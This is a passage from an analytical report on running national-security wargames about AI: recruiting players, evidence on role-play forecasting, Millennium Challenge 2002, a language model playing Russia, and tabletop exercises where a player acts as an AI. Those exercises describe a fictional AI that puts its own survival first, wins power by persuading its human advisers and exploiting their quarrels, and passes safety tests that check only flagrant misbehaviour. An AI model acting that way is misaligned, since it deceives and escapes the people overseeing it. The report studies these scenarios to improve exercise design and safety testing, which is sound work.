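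RAND's recruiters started with officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then added officials from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. They expanded the list through suggestions from people they had already invited, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and RAND's own AI policy experts. The current officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and most were civil servants. The former officials generally had at least five years in senior positions. RAND scheduled a session only when at least ten people with varied professional backgrounds could attend, so players' availability may explain some of the difference between the groups.

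Smith and colleagues could have used these differences to show whether players' requests varied with their backgrounds, by comparing what the 11 government players in run 4 asked for with what the junior analysts in run 3 wanted. Instead, they pool the results, attributing each point to "all exercises", two exercises or one without identifying the runs. For example, only one group warned about compromised telecommunications. If it was the group in run 4, that would suggest that experience in government helps people spot such problems, but if it was the group in run 3, organisers could worry less about seniority.

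The points that all four groups made are somewhat more credible because of the mix of professions, since no single profession can account for them, although the script still can. Separating the results by run would not give a clean comparison either, because RAND adjusted the scenario slightly as it went along and there was only one group of each kind. Because the fifty players decided in four groups, they provide closer to four observations than fifty. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to test three hypotheses about cyber weapons and nuclear crises. RAND's exercises were more exploratory and did not need that many players, but RAND could easily have added a page showing which themes came up in each run.

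### Role-play against expert judgement

Green has done the most direct work on whether expertise helps people predict what the parties to a conflict will do. He used real, concluded disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike, a quarrel over investment in a steel company and a protest by Dutch artists. Everyone received the same description and list of possible decisions. One group, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice, did the same task by email. Other participants, again mostly students, role-played the dispute, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

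Across six conflicts, 64% of the forecasts from role-plays were correct, compared with 37% from game theorists and 28% from unaided judgement. Picking at random would have scored 27%. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from a single case, about a drug company's board, in which they beat even the role-players. The other side in that case, the drug's consumers, took no part, so the board had nobody to negotiate with. In the five conflicts where the parties did interact, the game theorists scored 28% and the unaided judges 27%.

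Several commentators replied that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three disputes similar to those that game theorists had chosen to study. Across the eight conflicts, 23 game theorists and a group of students using unaided judgement were each right in 31% of their forecasts (101 and 354 forecasts respectively). Role-plays were right in 62% of 105 forecasts, and were more accurate than both other methods in every conflict. The case closest to AI policy was a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria moved towards war over the water of the Euphrates. Nine of the ten student role-plays reached the actual decision. Six of the eight game theorists predicted it, as did about half of the students who only read the description.

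Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than newer ones. Before hearing any of these results, 77 academics, students, police educators, conflict practitioners and others estimated how each method would do. Their median guess was 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-plays, but the role-plays did better.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that some features of Green's first study had favoured the game theorists, and that role-play's true advantage was probably larger than the study found. But Armstrong had collected most of the role-play results in that study and worked with Green, so this is not an independent check. Recruitment is also a weakness, because Green wrote to 558 addresses and got forecasts from 21 game theorists, who were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each case.

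These experiments are good evidence that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking about it alone. They are much weaker evidence that any players will do, because Green hardly tested experts in roles. Only ten of the role-players in the nurses' dispute had relevant experience, as union negotiators, managers or mediators. They played in two groups, which bargained for an hour and a half and had still not agreed when Green stopped them. The other groups took an hour at most. When asked what would have happened next, both experienced groups chose the actual decision, as did 16 of the other 20 groups. Two groups are too few to show whether experience matters, but their slower bargaining suggests that experienced people may play differently even when they reach the same answer.

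Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, extends the comparison to other kinds of expert. Experts who forecast without a formal method were right about a third of the time. Forecasters who reasoned from similar past conflicts in a structured way were right 45% of the time, still well below the role-plays' accuracy.

Experts can also surprise themselves when they play a role, so asking them what they would do is a poor substitute for putting them in the position. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators in a newly competitive market. The executives ignored the results because these clashed so badly with their own beliefs. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", to the company's detriment. This is one man's memory of one exercise, but it fits a finding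 from nuclear strategy. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an online wargame called SIGNAL. The presence of tailored nuclear weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game.

### What carries over to AI

Green could mark his participants' answers because the disputes had ended, but nobody can do that for a rogue AI system or a race to AGI. War on the Rocks describes the same difficulty in nuclear strategy, where researchers have no nuclear wars between states to observe. Organisers therefore can't measure whether 12 officials or 12 students come closer to what a government would do in an AI crisis, and have to choose between them by argument.

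Two features of Green's method weaken that argument. He gave participants a list of possible decisions, whereas an exploratory AI game is run largely to discover what the possible decisions are. His descriptions also came from people who knew the dispute. For one case he interviewed all three main participants, who then commented on his drafts. The students could do well without expertise because somebody had already selected the facts that mattered, but the designers of an AI scenario have to guess which facts will matter.

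If an AI researcher or a China specialist can spare only a few hours, organisers might therefore do better to have them revise the briefing than play. Correcting an impossible capability in the briefing helps every group that plays the scenario, while an expert player helps only one group and may dominate it. This is only an inference from Green's results, but organisers could test it by giving two sets of players the same crisis, one with a briefing that specialists had revised and one without.

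Organizers could also test players on past cases that resemble part of the problem, such as a company's response to the theft of its secrets. If a group reaches the same decision the company did, that is a reason to trust its judgment slightly more about companies, but not about how an AI system would behave.

### Officials, students and the public

Experiments that give officials and other people the same problem seem at first to conflict. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave a counterterrorism problem to military officers and then to students at an American public university. More than 90% of the officers recommended some action, but over a third of the students recommended doing nothing. The officers were also more willing to settle for a good-enough option, while the students tended to look for the best one. A report on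 an AI game played only by these students might therefore have overstated the restraint of national security decision makers.

Joshua Kertzer, who also led the survey work on misperception, reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2022. He collected experiments on both political elites and ordinary people that measured how much their answers changed when a detail of a scenario changed. The size of this effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%.

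Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this work in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that did not really test a political decision and combined others that were nearly the same, which raised the share showing a difference from 12% to 23%. They also found that most of the changes to the scenarios had little effect on either group, which makes the groups look alike even if they differ. Elites responded differently from the public to 43% of the 28 changes that clearly affected the public, and to 63% of the 30 that clearly affected elites. Both figures probably exaggerate the gap, because effects selected for being large in one group tend to look smaller in the other. Even so, 12% now looks like too low an estimate to justify assuming that students can stand in for officials.

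The studies also measure different things. Mintz and colleagues compared what people chose, while Kertzer compared how far their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Officers could be much readier to act than students and still respond in the same way to a clearer warning, for example. An organiser who wants to know what officials would recommend needs officials as players, but one who wants to know whether early attribution changes a committee's recommendation is asking about a shift, and can reasonably try both versions of the scenario on students first.

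How much officials differ from other players also depends on the subject. In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. That choice requires no professional knowledge. The gap may be wider for decisions that require it, such as ordering a data centre to shut down.

In games about technology, experienced players may miss what the technology changes. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games from 2023 in which every player had at least ten years in national security. CSIS varied what the players knew about a rival power's military use of AI and saw no effect on their strategies. AI may make little difference to such a crisis, or the players may not have seen what the difference in AI implied and so played the crisis they already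 knew. Running the same games with an AI researcher on each team would help show which explanation is right.

### When a mixed group goes wrong

Some players in a mixed group may stay quiet, especially around people who outrank them. Run 4 of Robot Insurgency seated three principals with eight current or former staff, some of whom may have spent their careers deferring to people of that rank. If the staff held back, the recommendation reflected the views of three people rather than 11. Run 3, with two senior analysts and nine junior ones, could have had a milder form of the same problem. Smith and colleagues describe an open discussion led by the facilitator, with no step in which players first answer privately.

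To reduce deference, organisers can ask each player to write down a recommendation privately before anyone speaks, then have the most junior people talk first and the player with the highest real rank talk last. Everyone writes again after the discussion. If the group's final answers repeatedly match its most senior member's first answer, that suggests deference, though the senior member may have been right. Real cabinets defer too, so a sponsor who wants to know how a cabinet would behave may not want the organisers to suppress it. In that case, the organisers can still collect written answers and let the discussion run as it normally would.

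There is little evidence for this remedy. The closest in Green's work is the steel company case, where he cast self-declared "natural leaders" as the chairman in eight groups and assigned the role at random in the other nine. Five groups of each kind reached the actual decision, so a confident chairman apparently did no harm. But the players were all students, and none of them had to work for the chairman after the game.

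Technical players can cause a less visible problem by settling a question meant for the whole group. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues left the players to judge whether an American company had reached AGI. Suppose the only AI researcher at the table says the company's claim is nonsense. The others have no means of disagreeing, so the discussion continues as if the adjudicator had ruled on it. The after-action report will then present one player's judgement as the committee's. RAND does not report that this happened, but leaving technical facts open makes it more likely. Most of Green's respondents expected conflict specialists to predict conflicts much better than the specialists actually did, which suggests that people readily trust experts too far. Players can likewise easily trust an AI researcher's view of what Beijing will do with a model because the researcher understands models.

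The organisers can prevent much of this by settling technical facts in writing, except those the question requires them to leave open. RAND's format already helps, because a subject expert from outside the committee gives the briefing and answers questions. For the facts that stay open, the organisers can seat two researchers who are known to disagree. The facilitator can ask each for a probability and a reason, and have the notetaker record whichever answer the group adopts as an assumption. Predd and colleagues also found that players' advice depended on what they believed AGI would do, so a lone researcher who supplies that belief may largely decide the recommendation.

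The same finding shows the danger of recruiting from one social circle. An organiser who filled the Two Moonshots committee only with people who worried most about China, or only with those who worried most about AI itself, could predict much of its advice before the session began. RAND did not do this deliberately, but it found some players through recommendations from earlier invitees and its own experts, and people tend to recommend those they know and respect. Its players had also agreed to spend two hours on AGI, which sets them apart from most of the government.

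Organisers should therefore write down the two or three disagreements most likely to affect the result, ask candidates about them before sending invitations, and give each side several seats. They can also limit referrals to a third of the places and run the game again with people from a different city or profession. Players in the first group may not notice that they come from the same circle until a second group behaves differently. How well these measures work in AI games is largely a matter of judgement, but surveys by Kertzer and colleagues give some reason to try them. In those surveys, thousands of foreign policy professionals shared a mistaken picture of the public, which adding more professionals would not have corrected.

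### Twelve seats for the stolen-model game

The invented game about stolen model weights had eight players. With 12, the organisers can give the American company its own team and add a fourth person to the Chinese team. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six and gives each player a named role, because small groups discuss a crisis in more depth. The government and Chinese teams below fit that range, but the company team has only three players.

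| Seat | Person to recruit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **US government** | | |
| National security adviser | Former deputy secretary | Knows how such a meeting reaches a recommendation; speaks last |
| Defence secretary | Serving civil servant from the department | Knows which military options exist and who must approve them |
| Commerce secretary | Official who has worked on export controls | Knows what the government can order a company to do |
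| Science adviser | AI researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities | Can judge what a thief could do with the weights |
| White House chief of staff | Mayor or state emergency manager with no background in AI | Questions what the others take for granted, especially about the public |
| **The company** | | |
| Chief executive | Former executive of an AI company | Knows what a board and investors would resist, and has no current employer to protect |
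| Head of security | Engineer who has handled a serious breach | Knows how little a company may have established nine days after a theft |
| Chief scientist | Second AI researcher, who disagrees with the first about how much the theft matters | Stops either researcher from settling technical questions alone |
| **Chinese leadership** | | |
| Party leader | Specialist in Chinese elite politics | Knows what a leader could concede without looking weak |
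| Minister of state security | Specialist in China's intelligence services | Can judge how much the leadership would have known about the theft |
| Foreign minister | Former diplomat who served in Beijing | Knows how officials there would read a private warning |
| Head of the AI laboratory | Specialist in China's AI industry | Can estimate how soon a Chinese laboratory could use the model |

This plan gives no seats to general AI policy analysts, who filled most of the seats in Robot Insurgency. They would be more useful checking the scenario before the game, because much of what they know can go into a briefing. The plan also leaves the science adviser as the government's only source of technical advice apart from the company. If the blue team complains that it cannot judge the company's claims, the organisers should take into account that they gave it only one researcher.

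Two late cancellations would still leave ten players, RAND's minimum. The organisers could manage without the foreign minister, since the specialist in elite politics can cover some of the same topics, and without the defence secretary, if the former deputy secretary came from that department. The mayor and the second researcher should stay, even though neither adds a new government department or field, because without them nobody is likely to challenge the officials' view of the public or the remaining researcher's account of the model.

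## Building a red team, including one that plays the AI

The Chinese team in the stolen-model game now has four specialists. Before the game, the organisers have to tell them what they may do, what they know and what would count as success. If the organisers restrict them too tightly, the specialists will only be following a script. In a game about loss of control, someone also has to play the AI, which is a harder role to fill.

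### Three meanings of "red team"

In a wargame, the red team plays an opponent. Military staffs also use the phrase for people who criticise their own side's plans. The US Army's red teaming handbook, quoted in the Australian defence publication The Forge, describes the practice as techniques for challenging assumptions and exposing flaws. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues that the army needs trained critics in its divisions, brigades and battalions as well as in higher headquarters. AI companies use "red team" for testers who attack a model, for instance by trying to get it to explain how to make a weapon.

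A government worried about stolen model weights could use all three kinds of red team. Testers could try to strip the safeguards from a copy of the model and report what a thief could do with it. A critic could look for unstated assumptions in the government's emergency plan. The Chinese team would respond to blue's moves with its own. Sponsors who ask for "red teaming" should say which kind they want, because only an opponent forces blue to deal with an enemy's response.

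### What a free opponent adds and costs

A scripted opponent can only do what the organisers thought of. Suppose their script has Beijing deny stealing a model's weights. A team free to choose China's moves might instead publish them. Once everyone had the weights, American pressure on Beijing would serve no purpose, and Blue's plan would fail for a reason nobody in the white cell had considered.

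Letting red move freely gives the organisers less control. No two groups of players face the same crisis, so comparing them becomes much harder. Red can also end the game early. If the sponsor paid to learn how Washington would negotiate in secret, and red publishes the weights in turn one, there are no secret negotiations left to study. The organisers then have to choose between respecting red's move and answering the sponsor's question. The US military faced that choice in a very large exercise in 2002.

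### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that relied on knowing the enemy far better than before. A supporting idea, operational net assessment, combined intelligence from many sources to help a commander's staff anticipate how an enemy would react.

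The scenario was set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led an opposing force of 90 and played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the game would be free play and that the opposing force could win.

Two detailed accounts cover what followed. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the 752-page official report. Van Riper wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) before the exercise had ended. The researcher Nate Jones recalls in The Spokesman-Review that the Pentagon released it, with redactions, in 2024, eleven years after he asked for it.

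Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last being surrender. Van Riper took its deadline, 27 July, as the likely start of an invasion. He tried twice to open talks and failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and blue did not react. He then struck first, with missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko counts 19 American ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper told him the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

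Kernan now had real troops waiting at American bases for a landing that the exercise required, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He ordered the white cell to refloat the ships, and later told Zenko that he had little choice. Van Riper adds in his report that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had worked out the damage from the hits in the simulation, but control overruled him and declared four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that control had worked backwards from the "minimal ships" blue needed to continue.

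Blue learned from the attack and fended off the next ones, while control kept narrowing what red could do. The table lists the main limits Van Riper recorded, with the reasons he says control gave or acted on.

| When | Control's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Blue's forces entered the Gulf without interference from red | Blue could not revise its orders during the gap between two phases |
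| First two days | Red could not obscure how far its national leader backed the rogue general | Too few people from other US departments to handle the problem |
| 29 July | At night, blue's land forces could start a fight and red's could not | Too few staff to support play around the clock |
| 29 July | The exercise director began to direct red's forces himself | Blue was not ready for the landing, and the simulation had to match live events |
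| 29 July | No chemical weapons | Out of character for the rogue general |
| 1 August | No chemical weapons, on a second request | Blue's response would need a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had |
| 5 August | Red's troops on two of four disputed islands surrendered | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Control set the rogue general's location each day until blue killed him in a planned raid | Blue had failed to find him |

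Control ordered red to switch on air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any surviving radars before the landing. According to Zenko, control also forbade red to shoot at blue's troop transports. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days and served as an adviser for the rest of the exercise. He concluded that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise. Joint Forces Command conceded in the official report, which Zenko quotes, that it had constrained red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a blue victory.

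### The organisers' reply

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, whose office designed the experiment, answered the criticism at a press conference in September 2002 (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). They mainly argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. They had 11 concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives to try, many of which depended on the landing, and the troops and aircraft could not wait. Cash added that Van Riper had confused an opposing force, which fights blue, with a red team in the critics' sense, which attacks a concept from the day someone starts writing it.

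Restoring the fleet was reasonable, because if the organisers had stopped after the first attack, they would have learned nothing about most of what they had come to test. But the need to continue testing did not justify directing red's forces and then counting blue's success as evidence for the concepts. Kernan denied that he had fixed the outcome in advance, but his denial is hard to reconcile with the official report.

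Kernan also questioned the attack itself. The simulation had copied the positions of the real ships, which had to stay in narrow training lanes, so the virtual fleet sat close to shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because the model kept firing them at civilian traffic. If he is right, the 19 sinkings, which came largely from the model, are weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. Blue's failure to foresee the attack came from the players and their intelligence tool, and does not depend on where the ships were. Cash, who could see both sides, knew the attack was coming, but blue's staff did not, even though the tool was meant to warn them. Van Riper points out that a blue assessment dated 15 July had noted training consistent with a coordinated strike on a valuable American ship.

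The organisers' refusal to let Van Riper use chemical weapons is harder to judge because they explained it in several ways. Control told him that such an attack was out of character, and later that it raised a problem of secrecy. Kernan told reporters that the troops had no time to wait for the chemicals to clear. Secrecy and lack of time are reasonable practical grounds, and only the first explanation depends on how the enemy would behave. Van Riper disputed that explanation, writing that the character he had been given included a readiness to use chemical weapons if blue invaded.

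Zenko describes Van Riper as a known sceptic of the new concepts who set out to win outright and expose them, so his copies of control's messages are better evidence than his verdicts on how much each restriction mattered. Kernan, one of the organisers, expected some ideas to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, published before the exercise. Afterwards he told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and operational net assessment was not one of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless reported that no concept had received a failing grade, which made some people wonder whether the test had been hard enough.

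Kernan himself mentioned a better arrangement. He said that organisers of a pure simulation can stop, reset and rerun it as often as they need. He could have let red play freely on computers first and staged the landing separately as training. Organisers of an AI tabletop exercise can reset much more easily because they have no paratroopers waiting. They may still feel some of the same pressure if the briefing for the second turn is already printed and a sponsor is due that afternoon.

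### Playing a foreign government

Even a red team that is free to act as it chooses can misrepresent the opponent through mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. This is especially likely when red's players come from blue's own capital, as in the crisis games Schelling recalled, where Americans played the Soviets. Players of Intelligence Rising have also found China difficult to portray.

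In Millennium Challenge the mistake occurred in the white cell. The staff who wrote blue's intelligence reports assumed that when blue destroyed red's communications, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned for this. He used couriers for sensitive messages, had airfields signal with lights, and gave subordinates orders broad enough to act on without hearing from him. He had to brief the white cell in detail before it dropped what he called its "mirror image" of his forces. A game about China should therefore have at least one China specialist advising the white cell, as well as those on the red team. Adjudicators who think Beijing works like Washington can rule against an accurate Chinese move because it looks strange to them.

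Red team members can also make their assumptions visible by writing down, before play, what the leadership most fears losing, who inside the government might object to a bold move, and which past decision supports each answer. An answer that no past decision supports may well reflect the player's own reasoning rather than the leadership's. A specialist who is not playing can then challenge the answers.

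Governments also disagree internally, and a team that sits around one table tends to forget it. In Millennium Challenge, an ambassador played the country's supreme leader, and he and Van Riper each hid some of their plans from the other. Van Riper learned the ambassador's real objectives only afterwards, from the ambassador's notes. In the stolen-model game, the organisers could tell the minister of state security about the theft and leave the party leader to find out. The person who answers Blue's private warning may then not know about the theft. This takes more of the white cell's time, since someone has to carry separate messages, but it requires little else.

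### An AI-run Russia

Human specialists are scarce, so some organisers have tried to replace them with a language model. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had one play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports the test, which was meant to evaluate the AI opponent rather than the human players.

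In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. In each of the game's five turns, the attachés first submitted their countries' priorities and then had 30 minutes to reach a majority for a joint NATO response. If they failed, NATO did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. The model, which Wolfe calls "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", received the same scenario information and produced a single Russian decision each turn. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

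The institute gave the model written instructions that assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. Certain events shifted the weights slightly, so that a violent act by NATO, for example, added 0.1 to the Ministry of Defence's weight. The instructions also included an escalation penalty, calculated by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

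The model, playing Russia, gave the attachés difficult choices. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged film that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint to avoid losing the argument in public. Wolfe reports that attachés and outside experts found the mix of legal claims, deniable action and limited force recognisably Russian.

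The model never threatened to use nuclear weapons and always stayed below open conflict. This isn't a finding about Russia because, as Wolfe acknowledges, the instructions penalised escalation. The four outside specialists on Russia who reviewed the moves thought the model was too logical and measured. They expected more bluffing, more sensitivity to humiliation and occasional disproportionate action. Participants also noticed that the pressure rose steadily whatever NATO did, so the opponent sometimes looked scripted. The weights were apparently too small to change its behaviour. The instructions also left out Russian military intelligence.

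The model's factual mistakes caused a subtler problem, because Blue could not tell them from Russian bluffs. Much of a crisis game is supposed to be practice in reading an opponent's intentions. The model cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Russia might well make a false legal claim on purpose, and exposing it would be a sensible response. But the model also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas that Poland does not buy, which looks like an error.

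Wolfe recommends that the model state its objective at the start, then list the alternatives it rejected each turn and give its reasons. That would help the gamemaster catch mistakes, although a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. A more informative step would be to have human specialists play Russia in the same scenario and ask reviewers to rate both sets of moves without knowing which came from the model. Wolfe reports no such comparison, so the test shows that a language model can keep experienced officers busy and divided for five turns, but not whether it does so as well as four Russia specialists would.

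Organisers can give a model the same NATO move 50 times and count how often it responds with ships, sanctions or talks. The test did not use this advantage over a human team, which answers once and remembers what it said. The spread of responses would describe the model and its instructions, not the Kremlin, but organisers could use it to judge whether the response their players faced was typical of the model. Some researchers go further and let language models play every side.

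### Playing the AI itself

Specialists on Russia can compare a red team's moves with the country's past behavior, but no one has such a record for an AI system more capable than any person. The best-known attempt to play such a system is a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems improve their successors until they surpass people by the end of 2027. The exercise starts from a similar forecast and lets the players change what follows.

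Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one session, describes about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and another the whole community of AI safety researchers. Other sessions have had players for China, Europe and the leading AI companies. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. Sentient Futures, which adapted the exercise to study the future of animals, fitted four rounds into three hours.

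The AI player rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, which may match human values, differ from them or combine the two. Adler's roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Rolling dice keeps both the player and the organisers from choosing a convenient villain. If three of a die's six faces stand for hostile goals, about half the sessions will have a hostile AI however the humans play, so the number of such sessions is not evidence of how likely a hostile AI is in reality.

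Because the dice assign the AI's goals at random, the game could also serve as an experiment. If the organisers kept the result of each roll secret and recorded it over many sessions, they could check whether the human players behaved differently when the AI was hostile. If the players trusted a hostile AI as readily as a friendly one, the organisers would have learned something about people without needing to know how a superintelligence thinks.

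The central weakness, as Adler admits, is that he is not a superintelligence, and he assumes a real one would plan better than he does. The format makes this worse by giving the AI player the same 30 minutes as everyone else to plan several months, when a fast AI system would have far more time to think than its human opponents.

How much a session shows therefore depends on who wins. If the AI player loses, we learn little, because a more capable mind might have won. If the player wins with a plan that a person devised in half an hour, an AI at least as clever might succeed with it too. But this holds only if the plan caused the win. In another session the AI won easily, partly by persuading the people who relied on it for advice, and it used every quarrel among the humans to advance its aims. That takeover depended on how persuasive the game allowed the AI to be. One player was convinced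 afterward that persuasion could lead to an early takeover, but was unsure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as they are in these exercises.

A different result from that session holds up better. The AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Finding that gap doesn't require superintelligence, and people who test real models can check whether their own tests have it.

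The same session shows how much the choice of roles matters. The organisers had asked the Chinese team to play a highly competent government that considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. They used this "Optimal China" to test whether such a government could bring about a pause in AI development, not to forecast Beijing's behaviour. It failed because China had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead in the race and did not care about the risk of an AI takeover. In an earlier session with a similarly worried and competent American government, the humans agreed on a pause and won easily. China made a counterproposal in that session, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back it against the United States. The player who took part in both sessions attributed the difference to America's lead in computing power and its influence abroad. That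 is plausible, but each version was played only once, and one of the people behind the exercise thought the Chinese team could have played more aggressively.

Designers also have to choose how many people play the AI. A company may run many copies of one model, and copies with different standing instructions can have different goals. In the Optimal China session, one player played all of them and sometimes set them against each other. The argument for using one player was that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organisers had largely assumed that concentration, so anyone who expects power to be more widely spread should add a second AI player and see whether the two cooperate.

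### Can organisers make up for the missing intelligence?

The simplest way to help the person playing the AI is to provide expert advisers. Specialists in computer security, finance and politics could start a week early and prepare plans for each possible roll of the dice. This makes up for the player's shortage of time and adds knowledge that one person lacks. The organisers could run some sessions with a lone player and others with an advised one. If the advised AI wins much more often, the lone players were understating the danger. If it doesn't, this shows only that more human help made no difference, because the advisers are still people and may share the other players' blind spots.

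The white cell could let the AI player read the other teams' orders before choosing a move, so that an ordinary person can imitate an AI that predicts what everyone will do. Complete access would go too far, since even a superintelligence can't read a note that someone passes by hand. A better rule would let the AI player see the plans of any team that consults the AI or discusses its plans on a connected device. The humans could then protect their plans by meeting in person and giving up the AI's advice, and the organisers would learn whether they are willing to do so.

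The white cell can also grant successes, such as announcing that the AI has broken into a bank or won over a senator, without asking the player how. This represents abilities that no human player has, but it is the easiest aid to misuse. In Unified Vision 2001, an exercise held the year before Millennium Challenge, control told Van Riper that American forces had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, according to Zenko, although blue's commander never knew where they were. The organisers had assumed that future sensors would find the missiles, yet Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts.

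Organisers of an AI game would repeat the mistake if they granted the AI a successful break-in and then reported that AI systems can break into banks. They can fairly report what the humans did next. They could also vary the number of successes they grant between sessions. If the humans keep control when the AI gets one free success per round but lose it when the AI gets three, the organisers have learned roughly how capable an AI their players could handle.

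These aids change what the human players face, so the sessions can still teach something about those players. But none of the aids makes a person choose as a superintelligence would, so a red team can't show which plan one would choose.

### Rules for red

Red should be free to do anything its real counterpart could do, except for a short list of moves that the organisers forbid before play, with a reason for each. For the Chinese team, one entry might read: "The team may not publish the weights in turn one, because the sponsor wants to study secret talks." The list should also describe the character red is playing and what would drive it to extremes, and red's leader should sign it. A signed description would probably have prevented the argument about chemical weapons.

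Red may still make a permitted move that wrecks the game. The white cell should then let blue respond, record what happened, announce a reset and restart from an earlier point. The after-action report should treat the two lines of play separately. If control needs red to do something, it should issue the event as an inject under its own name. The exercise director in 2002 instead sent orders through red's chain of command, which control should never do because no one can tell afterwards which decisions in the record were red's.

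Red should know what its real counterpart could have learned from spies, diplomats and newspapers, but nothing about the organisers' timetable. Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly" when blue would have to do certain things, an advantage that came partly from the exercise's schedule. No team should know which turn is the last, because players who expect no consequences may be reckless. Red does need to know about practical limits before it plans, so one member of the white cell should act as its contact. An AI player also needs a written list of the systems the AI can reach at the start of the game.

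Organisers need to define victory just as carefully. At the end of Millennium Challenge, blue had achieved most of its aims, but Van Riper noted that red still held the southern mainland. Kernan then maintained that the exercise had never been about winning. A team told simply to win may also take risks that no government would. Organisers can avoid both problems by giving each team two or three aims before play, including something it wants to prevent. The Chinese team might want to keep the stolen model, escape sanctions and avoid a war, and it could do all three without defeating blue.

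The organisers can seal the AI player's dice-rolled goals in an envelope and open it at the debrief. They should then judge the AI by those goals. The main goal of Adler's AI was to survive, and it could have done so in a world where the humans also did well.

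## Deciding what each move leads to

In the stolen-model game, the theft has already happened when play begins. If the organisers started the game a month earlier and the Chinese team ordered its intelligence service to copy the weights, someone would have to decide whether the attempt worked. RAND's Day After exercises avoid this problem by scripting the second turn in advance, but a game in which moves have consequences needs an adjudicator. A single ruling can change the rest of the game, since blue has no crisis to handle if the theft fails.

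The adjudicator can apply fixed rules, use their own judgement, weigh the players' arguments or use a group's numerical estimate. Every method relies on somebody's beliefs about how the world works. The methods differ mainly in whose beliefs they use and whether anyone else can see them.

### Tables, dice and umpires

In the 1820s a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, turned his father's tabletop battlefield into a game on maps, called Kriegsspiel, and presented it to the chief of the general staff. Officers on each side wrote orders. An umpire moved the troops and showed each side only the enemy troops it could have seen. When a battery fired on a line of infantry, the umpire rolled dice and read the losses from a table.

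Two umpires with the same orders and the same roll would reach the same result, and an officer who objected could check it in the tables. By the 1870s, however, many umpires had dropped the tables because they were too slow for real operations, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026). In 1876 the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois argued for this "free" Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced umpire would hear the orders and simply announce what happened. This made the game depend heavily on the umpire, and War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes a complaint from the period that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

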